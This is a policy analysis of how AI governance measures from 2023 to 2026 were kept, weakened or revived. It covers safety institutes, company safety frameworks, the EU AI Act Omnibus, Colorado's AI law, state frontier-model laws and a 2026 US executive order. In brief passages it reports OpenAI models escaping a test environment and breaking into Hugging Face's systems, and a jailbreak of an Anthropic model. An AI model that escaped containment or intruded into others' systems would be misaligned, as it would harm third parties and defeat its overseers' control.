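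The **network of national institutes** originated in Seoul, where leaders said they wanted to link the public bodies that test AI models. It began work in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its members have since run joint tests to find out why different teams get different results from the same model. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name as the US institute had done six months earlier. The Paris Call's signatories nevertheless turned to this network for evaluation methods that countries could compare, so they did not have to create a new one.

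The **UK AI Security Institute** is the strongest case of continuity. The British government set it up as the AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit and gave it its current name in February 2025, days after the Paris summit. Ministers told it to concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and to leave aside bias and freedom of speech.

This was a loss for people who cared about discrimination by AI systems, but it changed little for those mainly worried about the most dangerous abilities of advanced models, because the institute kept testing for them. It still publishes results on new models, including a December 2026 report on how well OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra could attack a simulated company network.

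### The American request about British testing

The institute's access to unreleased models is less secure than the institute itself, because that access depends on the cooperation of developers, most of them American. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September 2026 that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute.

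Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the British testers. According to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), officials wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted another justification for an American review first, "because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that Anthropic had now declined twice in a month to submit a model.

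The administration soon withdrew the request, the *Telegraph* reported on 11 October, leaving developers free to give the institute early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), another Reuters story, described this as a sign of a softer attitude to international safety work. It also noted that Trump's new AI task force had said two days earlier that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

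As far as public reports show, the interruption lasted a little over two weeks. The institute's December tests suggest that cooperation with OpenAI resumed, because it ran them with the models' safeguards off, which normally requires the developer's help. But the same thing could easily happen again, because the White House did not need a new law or the British government's agreement, and Anthropic's first refusal became public before anyone had reported an American request. The institute kept its staff, budget and mandate in September 2026, so a count of institutions would show no change, but it temporarily lost some of the access it needs for pre-release tests.

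### What companies promised at Seoul

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, even though China's government did not support the ministers' statement. Each company promised to publish a frontier safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework had to set thresholds at which the company would consider a model's severe risks intolerable, and explain how it would keep risks below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

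These commitments were in some ways firmer than the governments' own plans, because they set a deadline and described what a company would have to do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in March 2025, the month after the deadline. The other signatories had missed it and faced no formal penalty. Still, far fewer frameworks had existed before Seoul, and the practice of publishing them spread enough that California wrote it into law.

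By the New Delhi summit, companies were making different sorts of promises. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’* (2026) described a pledge concerning evidence about how people use AI and how it affects jobs. That evidence could be valuable, but collecting it would not require a company to hold back a dangerous model.

### How companies changed their pledges

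A company can change a published framework substantially while keeping its name. OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its *Preparedness Framework* removed persuasion from the risks it tracks and moved it to other policies. The revision also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI met certain conditions, such as publicly acknowledging the change. Even with these conditions, OpenAI's safeguards could now depend partly on those of its least careful leading competitor.

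Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause training. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023, had committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic reasoned that a careful company that stopped alone could leave the most advanced work to less careful ones. The argument has some force, since the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. But competitors were already racing in 2023, and a promise to stop only if others do gives little protection when nobody has agreed to stop.

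The change is also hard to reconcile with the promise that Anthropic and others made in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they could not control. Nobody formally withdrew that promise. In the Paris Call, which Anthropic signed nine months after Seoul, the signatories still cited the Seoul commitments as groundwork for their cooperation.

Later that November, Anthropic nonetheless delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

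A company can therefore abandon a promise and later do something close to what it had promised. But outsiders can rely less on the later decision, because Anthropic chose the length of the delay and can end it at any time. The delay may also have little direct effect. The AI Futures Project (2026), a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s ‘We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2’* that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay could matter more if competitors did the same, or if the extra weeks led to a safeguard that would otherwise have come too late.

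### How pledges compare with government measures

Procedurally, a pledge is about as easy to reverse as an executive order and much easier to reverse than a law. A law that requires companies to publish and follow their frameworks makes it harder to abandon them quietly, but a company may still be able to rewrite its own.

Anthropic's commitment to pause lasted about 29 months, nearly twice as long as Executive Order 14110. Two cases cannot establish that pledges last longer than orders, but they show that a commitment with little legal force does not necessarily end early. Companies also do not change leadership on a fixed electoral schedule, and Trump's inauguration did not formally change any company's framework.

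Competition is the greater threat to pledges. A company that keeps an expensive promise can lose customers to rivals that don't have the same expense. A law that applies to all of them removes much of that disadvantage. Pledges that seem independent could also fail together, because one company's retreat can make the next more likely, especially where a framework, like OpenAI's, allows weaker safeguards in response to a rival's behaviour.

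How long a pledge has lasted can also be misleading, because many pledges demand little at first. A company gives up almost nothing by promising to stop training dangerous models while its models are far from the relevant threshold. Its reasons to drop the pledge grow as its models approach that threshold and competition intensifies. The risk that it will do so probably rises just when the pledge would begin to matter, so several years of keeping the pledge are weak evidence that it will hold. Government measures can have the same problem, as the missing thresholds after Seoul suggest, but a company that wants to escape a law must at least persuade someone else.

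## AI statutes that were delayed, narrowed or challenged

A legislature can weaken a statute without repealing it, by delaying the date its duties begin or by amending them. Authorities can fail to enforce it, and in a federal country the national government can override a state law with national law, which is called pre-emption. The two most ambitious AI laws of 2024, the European Union's AI Act and Colorado's AI Act, are an early test of the common argument that legislation lasts even if executive orders and pledges are fragile.

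### How the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. According to the law firm CMS (2026), the bans on certain practices started in February 2025 and the rules on general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots, in August 2025. The largest group of duties concerns "high-risk" systems. Companies that sell these systems must manage risks, check their training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems in sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and policing were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for safety components of products such as medical devices and lifts were due a year later.

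The European Commission proposed the amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025 as part of a wider campaign to cut red tape. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, European leaders called for a "simplification revolution" in November 2024, three months after the AI Act entered into force, and the Commission has proposed ten simplification packages since February 2025.

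The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text of the Omnibus, give a more practical official reason for the delay: the technical standards companies needed to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. Governments were partly responsible for the lack of authorities. The AI Act had given them until 2 August 2025 to name these, and Austria's opposition Green party, Grüne (2026), complained almost a year after that deadline that the country still had none.

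The approaching start date then helped the amendment pass. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* records that the Parliament adopted its negotiating position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Talks with the governments stalled in late April over products that other safety laws already covered. Without an agreement, the duties would have started in August with no standards for companies to follow, and Mondaq, a legal news service, noted the pressure to finish. Negotiators reached a deal in early May. The European Parliament's *AI Act* gives the final vote as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. Opposition had barely grown, but many members no longer voted for the change. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun.

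The process took about eight months, compared with more than three years for the AI Act itself. Veto players usually protect the status quo, but here the law was about to change automatically in a way few of them thought workable, so they had a strong reason to agree quickly.

Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027, a delay of sixteen months, and AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028, a delay of twelve months. The Commission had wanted the rules to start when the standards were ready, with those dates as the latest possible start. Parliament and the governments made the dates fixed, so postponing them again would require another law.

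The harm from a delay depends on when the danger arrives. Over the five years from August 2026, a sixteen-month delay removes about 27 per cent of the time in which the stand-alone rules could have helped. Over two years, it removes two-thirds, which is close to the effect of a repeal.

The delay can also exempt some systems permanently. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, and the company can keep selling new units of the same model. A hiring system that first goes on sale in mid-2027 would have had to comply under the old date, but may never have to under the new one. The exemption may not last long for software that companies redesign often, and systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

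### What the Omnibus changed and what it left alone

Some duties were weakened as well as delayed. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The definition of "safety component" now excludes functions that only assist the user or improve performance, if their failure would not endanger anyone. The AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery, although the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

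Other parts became stronger. The Omnibus bans "nudification" apps, which produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban can also cover a general-purpose image generator if users can predictably make such images with it and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises advanced AI, gained wider responsibility for products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can inspect premises, seal records and impose daily penalties on companies that refuse to cooperate.

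The Omnibus did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, which matters most to anyone mainly worried about the most capable models. On 2 August 2026, as planned, the Commission gained the power to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Of the two members who steered the Omnibus through Parliament, Arba Kokalari described it as "pressing the pause button on the AI Act" and Michael McNamara as "preserving the AI Act's architecture". Kokalari's description is accurate for hiring systems and medical devices, and McNamara's for the general structure and the rules for frontier developers.

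The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when these powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That July, OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A *New York Times* investigation, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), reported that it was unclear whether the rules covered the breach, because the AI Act generally exempts testing before release. By late November the Commission had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, but *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) mentioned no fines or restrictions. Campaigners wanted the Commission to go further. Less than four months is too short to call this non-enforcement, but with so few staff the office may have to choose which companies it examines closely.

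The evidence of non-enforcement is stronger at national level. The nudification ban began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). A week earlier, 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported that Belgium's parliament had not set a date to vote on the necessary law. The ban was the most popular part of the Omnibus, so a lack of political support is unlikely to explain the missing frameworks.

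### Colorado's law before it took effect

Colorado passed its AI Act in May 2024, the first comprehensive AI law in any American state. It covered AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. Companies that built or used these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis expressed reservations when he signed it and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect.

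Colorado's AI law was to take effect on 1 February 2026. At a special session in August 2025, legislators could not agree on a rewrite, so they delayed the law to 30 June 2026. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April 2026, and the US Justice Department intervened in the case. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May.

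This was formally a repeal. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* says it will "repeal and reenact, with amendments" the part of the state code that contained the 2024 act. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) pointed out that the 2024 act would therefore never take effect in its original form.

The replacement is clearly weaker, but it keeps some protections. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* lists the duty of care and the annual impact assessments among the requirements that were dropped. Companies must still tell people when they use automated tools for a consequential decision, explain a decision that goes against someone, and offer a human review on request. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 for each violation. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes that the new law is firmer in one respect,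 because the attorney general must now write detailed rules, which had been optional. The biggest change is in prevention, since the old law required a company to look for discrimination in its system, whereas the new one relies much more on the affected person to notice a bad decision and challenge it.

Governor Polis signed both the original Colorado law and its rewrite, and Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored both, so the changes were not the work of hostile successors. The Colorado House Democrats credited many of the changes to a task force that Polis had convened and that had worked for six months. In the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, a co-sponsor said the bill reflected "years of work to find the right policy framework". xAI's lawsuit probably added urgency, but the rewrite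 had begun well before it.

The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, eleven months after the original date. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's suit could delay it further, and Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) described enforcement as suspended, although xAI had filed its suit against the earlier act. The attorney general has also said that enforcement will initially focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In a letter to the attorney general, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce objected that such a statement "does not bind future enforcement decisions" and asked for at least twelve more months after the final rules. Lenient enforcement is also easy to reverse,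 so companies that want lasting relief have to keep asking for changes to the law or its rules.

### Attempts to override state laws from Washington

Congress could block state AI laws even if it cannot agree on one of its own. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senators tried a softer version tied to federal broadband money, then voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove it. The moratorium had opponents in both parties, including many Republican governors and attorneys general who wanted to keep their states' powers. That autumn, supporters tried and failed to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill.

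Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025 titled *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. It also threatened part of those states' broadband funding and called for a draft pre-emption statute. The order could not override a state law by itself. Only the Constitution, a treaty, an act of Congress or a regulation authorised by such an act can do that, so the administration had to persuade either judges or legislators.

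The order criticised Colorado's act by name, and the Justice Department's intervention there is the closest the federal government has come to displacing a state AI law. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* includes the intervention, the delays and the lawsuit among the events that led to the repeal. But the state legislature itself repealed the act, which addressed discrimination, not the dangers of frontier models.

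The same has not happened to any state law on frontier developers. California's has been in force since January 2026. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reported that New York has opened registration for developers before its law takes effect on 1 January 2027. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. The threat may still have discouraged other states from legislating, which a list of surviving laws would not show.

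Congress now seems less likely to override state AI laws. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compared the three main federal proposals on frontier AI in early December: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would leave stronger state laws in place, but none has passed.

WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) reports that the November 2026 elections gave the Democrats 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169, and 55 Senate seats to 44, with some results outstanding. From January, the Democrats can block any pre-emption bill. They cannot easily pass a strong AI law, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto would take 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. Nor can they easily end the administration's lawsuits, so the midterms have made state laws safer from Congress than from the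 courts. They can also investigate, and WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas about how agencies and developers handle AI safety.

### Which kinds of weakening occurred

| Form | Who has to act | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The legislature | EU high-risk duties moved by 12 to 16 months; Colorado's act moved from February to June 2026 |
| Amendment | The legislature | The EU narrowed some duties and added new bans and powers |
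| Repeal with a weaker replacement | The legislature | Colorado, May 2026, before the original took effect |
| Non-enforcement | Nobody, or an agency or court | Some EU countries lacked authorities; a court blocked Colorado's first act |
| Pre-emption | Congress, or an agency with power from Congress | None, despite repeated attempts in 2025 |

Most of the duties that legislators delayed or removed had not yet taken effect. The EU's general-purpose model rules already applied, and they came through the same negotiations almost unchanged. The duty on staff training was an exception, because it was softened even though it had applied since February 2025. Policy feedback is one possible explanation for the pattern, since a rule that has not taken effect has opponents but few defenders with money at stake. The general-purpose model rules also had other advantages, including a narrower group of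 companies to oppose them and no dependence on the late product standards.

Counting only repeals would be misleading for both laws. Colorado's act would count as repealed, though several of its disclosure duties have successors, and the AI Act would count as surviving, though its largest group of duties has not started to apply. A constant hazard rate also fits poorly, because the risk to each law was concentrated in the months before its duties were due to start. That risk did not depend on a change of party, since in Colorado the same governor and lead sponsor weakened their own law.

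Legislation therefore does last, as the reply holds, but it may not take effect on schedule. Even so, more survived of both statutes than of the companies' reporting duty under Executive Order 14110, which ended with no replacement. The statutes' supporters might have protected them better by getting standards and authorities ready on time than by making repeal harder, because the lack of preparation gave legislators in Brussels a respectable reason to delay.

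## Policy ideas that returned after the measures carrying them were revoked

No federal rule replaced the reporting duty that ended with Executive Order 14110. But California legislators had started to reuse the order's wording while it was still in force, and in June 2026 Trump himself signed an order on powerful models. Most of what returned consists of four *templates*, meaning definitions, thresholds, duties or procedures that later measures can copy. These are a threshold of 10^26 training operations, a legal definition of a powerful general-purpose model, a duty to publish a safety framework and report incidents, and government testing before release.

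Two measures can look alike without one having influenced the other. Borrowing is documented only if the later text repeats distinctive wording from the earlier one, or if legislators or lawyers who studied the later text name the earlier one as its source.

### The threshold of 10^26 operations

The threshold began as a stopgap in Biden's order, which the Federal Register prints as 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations".

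State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024, just over three months after Biden signed the order. An early version covered models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The order used the same number and phrase, which is unlikely to be a coincidence, and the legal blog Inside Global Tech reported that the bill drew on concepts from the order. The final version added a second test, that the training had cost more than $100 million.

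Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that a rule based on a model's size and cost could miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous. He then convened a working group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. The California State Assembly described Wiener's next bill, SB 53, as narrower than SB 1047 and as an attempt to implement the group's recommendations.

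Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed the earlier bill. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), repeats that bill's threshold word for word, although he had objected to it. He may have minded the threshold less this time because the new law required less of the companies above it. SB 53 also counts the computation a developer uses for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

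Other states then copied California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) found that the three laws share a "core regulatory template" and that the Illinois act closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of the other two. The European Union's AI Act also uses training computation to decide which general-purpose models face its strictest rules, but its threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the states' threshold.

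A company can use a compute threshold to determine before training whether a rule will apply. But compute is a poor measure of danger because better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less computation. SB 53 allows for this by requiring a state department to recommend updates every year from January 2027. The department must also follow any definition in federal law that suits the act's purposes, so Congress could replace the threshold that California took from a president's order.

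### The definition of a powerful model

Biden's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" combined two tests, generality and skill at dangerous tasks.

California's SB 53 defines the models it covers separately from the dangers it addresses. A "frontier model" is any general-purpose model above the compute threshold, whether or not anyone has shown it to be dangerous. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human supervision; or a model "evading the control" of its developer or user.

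California's law is easier to apply because a model's size determines whether its developer must assess the dangers. Under Biden's definition, a developer could have argued that its model was not covered because it was not good enough at anything dangerous, but officials would have wanted to find out whether that was true.

The evidence that SB 53 borrowed from Biden's order is weaker here. Both name the same three dangers, but so did many other documents of the time, including the ministers' statement from the Seoul summit. SB 53 describes a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of "distinctive tasks". That description is much closer to wording the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, before Biden issued his order.

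The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes the opening words of its definition of catastrophic risk from California's law, including the figure of 50 people. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Governor Newsom's signing statement had called the California law a blueprint for other states.

### Published frameworks, incident reports and audits

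The duty to publish a safety framework came mainly from the companies' own voluntary frameworks. Biden's order made developers report to the government in confidence, but did not require them to publish anything. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough.

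SB 1047 had gone further than either. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* would have required developers to have a written safety protocol and the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" before training a covered model. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) lists annual audits and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents among the bill's other requirements.

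SB 53 left out the shutdown requirement and the audits. A large developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework, but it chooses the framework's thresholds and safeguards itself. It can also weaken them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This rule would not have prevented changes like those OpenAI and Anthropic made to their frameworks, but it does make unannounced changes illegal. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

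Some provisions that California dropped came back in other states. New York's deadline for incident reports is 72 hours, as in SB 1047, although many data-breach laws use the same period. Illinois brought back the audit requirement, and from 2028 large developers must hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance. The law firm Latham & Watkins found nothing comparable in the California or New York laws. Fines in Illinois reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

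These duties then returned to the federal level in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill. It would make the largest developers publish frameworks, report incidents and undergo audits twice a year. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), it would also suspend state laws on model development for three years, including those in California, New York and Illinois. Had Congress passed the bill, it would have made the states' template national law while displacing the state statutes that had preserved it.

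### Government testing before release

This template survived from August 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models "prior to and following their public release", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Biden's order had required companies to share the results of their own tests, but had not given the government a right to run tests itself. The 2024 agreements were also voluntary, covered only two companies and did not provide for public reporting.

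The institute's successor, CAISI, kept testing models and signed up more developers in 2026. None of the three state laws provides for government testing. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess their models, but lets them choose the testers.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order whose official text is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it concerns protecting government networks and other vital systems from AI-assisted attacks. Section 3 deals with the models, and gave several agencies 60 days to set up a process with three parts:

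- A classified benchmark measures models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign electronic intelligence and protects military networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
- Developers can ask whether a model qualifies and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". These are organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that would use the model to strengthen their defences before the public could use it.
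- Nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

A benchmark tests for the ability that worries officials, so it could identify an efficient model that used little computation. But nobody can run it until the model exists. The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that, because the criteria are secret, a developer may not know beforehand whether its model will qualify. Outsiders also can't judge whether the NSA set a sensible threshold.

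| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | SB 53 (2025) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", until Commerce set other terms | The same words | Secret benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" |
| Dangers named | Weapons, cyberattacks, "evasion of human control" | Weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes, "evading the control" of people | Cyberattacks |
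| Duty on developers | Commerce "shall require" reports on training, security and tests | Large developers "shall" publish a framework; all frontier developers report incidents | None |
| Government testing before release | None in the order; separate voluntary agreements | None | Voluntary, for "up to 30 days" |

The Congressional Research Service described some of the new order's tasks as "similar to" those in Biden's order, which shows only that the tasks are alike. The link to the 2024 testing agreements is better documented. Davis Wright Tremaine traced CAISI's testing process to the Biden administration and expected the centre's work to contribute to the new reviews.

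### Why Trump signed it

Trump had promised the opposite. The 2024 platform pledged to repeal "the dangerous executive order that hinders AI innovation", as quoted in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026). The investor Ben Horowitz, who had discussed the subject with Trump over dinner, argued at the time that the government should regulate AI once something happened that required it.

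In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 critical flaws in open-source software in one month, according to Lau and colleagues. An attacker with a similar model could find such flaws before anyone repaired them. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the executive order to the new models. The risk also fitted the administration's existing priorities, because officials could treat it as a national security issue without returning to the broader idea of AI safety they had rejected in 2025.

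Even so, the order nearly failed. Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already on their way. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had telephoned that morning to warn that voluntary review could become licensing and slow American companies down. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also lobbied against the draft. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed, and Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's movement had just called for mandatory tests.

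The order that Trump signed twelve days later was almost the same as the draft. The maximum period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and the Commerce Secretary gained a formal place in the consultations. The order's ban on licensing was already in the draft. Sean Cooksey of BGR Group, a lobbying firm, concluded that Sacks had perhaps won the battle over timing but "lost the war".

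### The June restrictions

The new process was not ready when officials faced their first difficult case. Amazon's chief executive reportedly told Bessent about a jailbreak in Anthropic's Fable 5, a way around its safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and the closely related Mythos 5. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that a narrow jailbreak did not justify withdrawing them.

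On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The bar on licensing in Trump's order did not protect Anthropic, because it covers only what officials do under the section containing it, and Commerce relied on export-control law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this use of the law unprecedented. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and its published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had held that using software remotely was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued.

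On 26 June Commerce allowed about 100 vetted organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it lifted the controls entirely but reserved the right to reconsider. Meanwhile, at the White House's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to roughly 20 approved partners.

By then some executives at leading developers wanted formal rules. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026), drawing on a Politico report, quoted one who called the situation "a de facto European-style licensing regime". A software trade association wanted a formal process in place of "a one-off license". A company can use a published rule to plan a release and to challenge a decision that departs from the rule. In June, companies could not tell what would satisfy officials, and some feared that asking would provoke more restrictions. Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted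 this in May, warning that without an orderly process the White House would improvise under pressure and overreach.

Not everyone shared this preference, and it may not have lasted. ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) reported that founders and investors were delighted in October that the president wanted the industry to police itself. Most of them do not run companies whose models the government might hold back, so they had less to gain from a predictable review.

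### The unpublished framework and the White House accord

The agencies finished their voluntary framework in early August, and the White House presented it to leading developers on 4 August but did not publish the text. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the framework covers advanced closed models that pose a national security risk, but that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" had a clear definition. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appeared to fall outside it. If so, the government would have no review process for the Chinese models that worry it most. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that a rulebook known only to the companies could not protect the public.

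The next measure was a public promise by companies. On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure that models do not break into other systems.
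2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no legal duty, although it says that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. Amodei described it as only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

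Mascellino reported that the six firms had also promised to meet regularly to work out safety standards for the industry. Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028, so the voluntary audits could begin first.

### Why these ideas came back

One explanation, which fits the state laws best, is that ideas survive in documents and in the people who write them. The threshold in Biden's order reappeared with the same wording in SB 1047 and then in SB 53, and the same senator wrote both California bills. Both also include plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that has little to do with the rest of either bill. SB 1047 never became law, yet later statutes took about as much from it as from Biden's order, which was in force for almost fifteen months.

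People carried over less of the Biden policy when the federal government returned to the subject. Saif Khan, a Commerce Department adviser under Biden, complained in June that officials had done "no preparatory work" and hired no experts. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) quoted another former Biden official, Asad Ramzanali, who thought the United States lacked the foundation of technology law that other countries had built. Dean Ball, the main writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, did help carry over the idea of early access. He had joined Frazier in proposing that the government have a period to try out models before their release.

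Alternatively, governments with similar problems may reach similar answers independently. Anyone worried about what a new model can do will want to examine it before its release. Trump's order fits this explanation fairly well, since it has the same purpose as earlier testing arrangements but a different lead agency, a different measure and hardly any shared wording. The accord fits too, since its layers look more like the way large companies already handle their accounts than like SB 1047's audits. Those companies use internal controls, internal checks, an outside auditor and a board committee.

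The third possibility is that more capable models forced the change. This best explains the timing and why the order covers only cyberattacks. It does not explain the state laws, because California and New York had acted before Mythos existed and Illinois followed the text of their laws. It also does not explain why Trump rejected a draft in May and signed nearly the same one in June, when the models had not changed. Lobbying and divisions within the administration also mattered.

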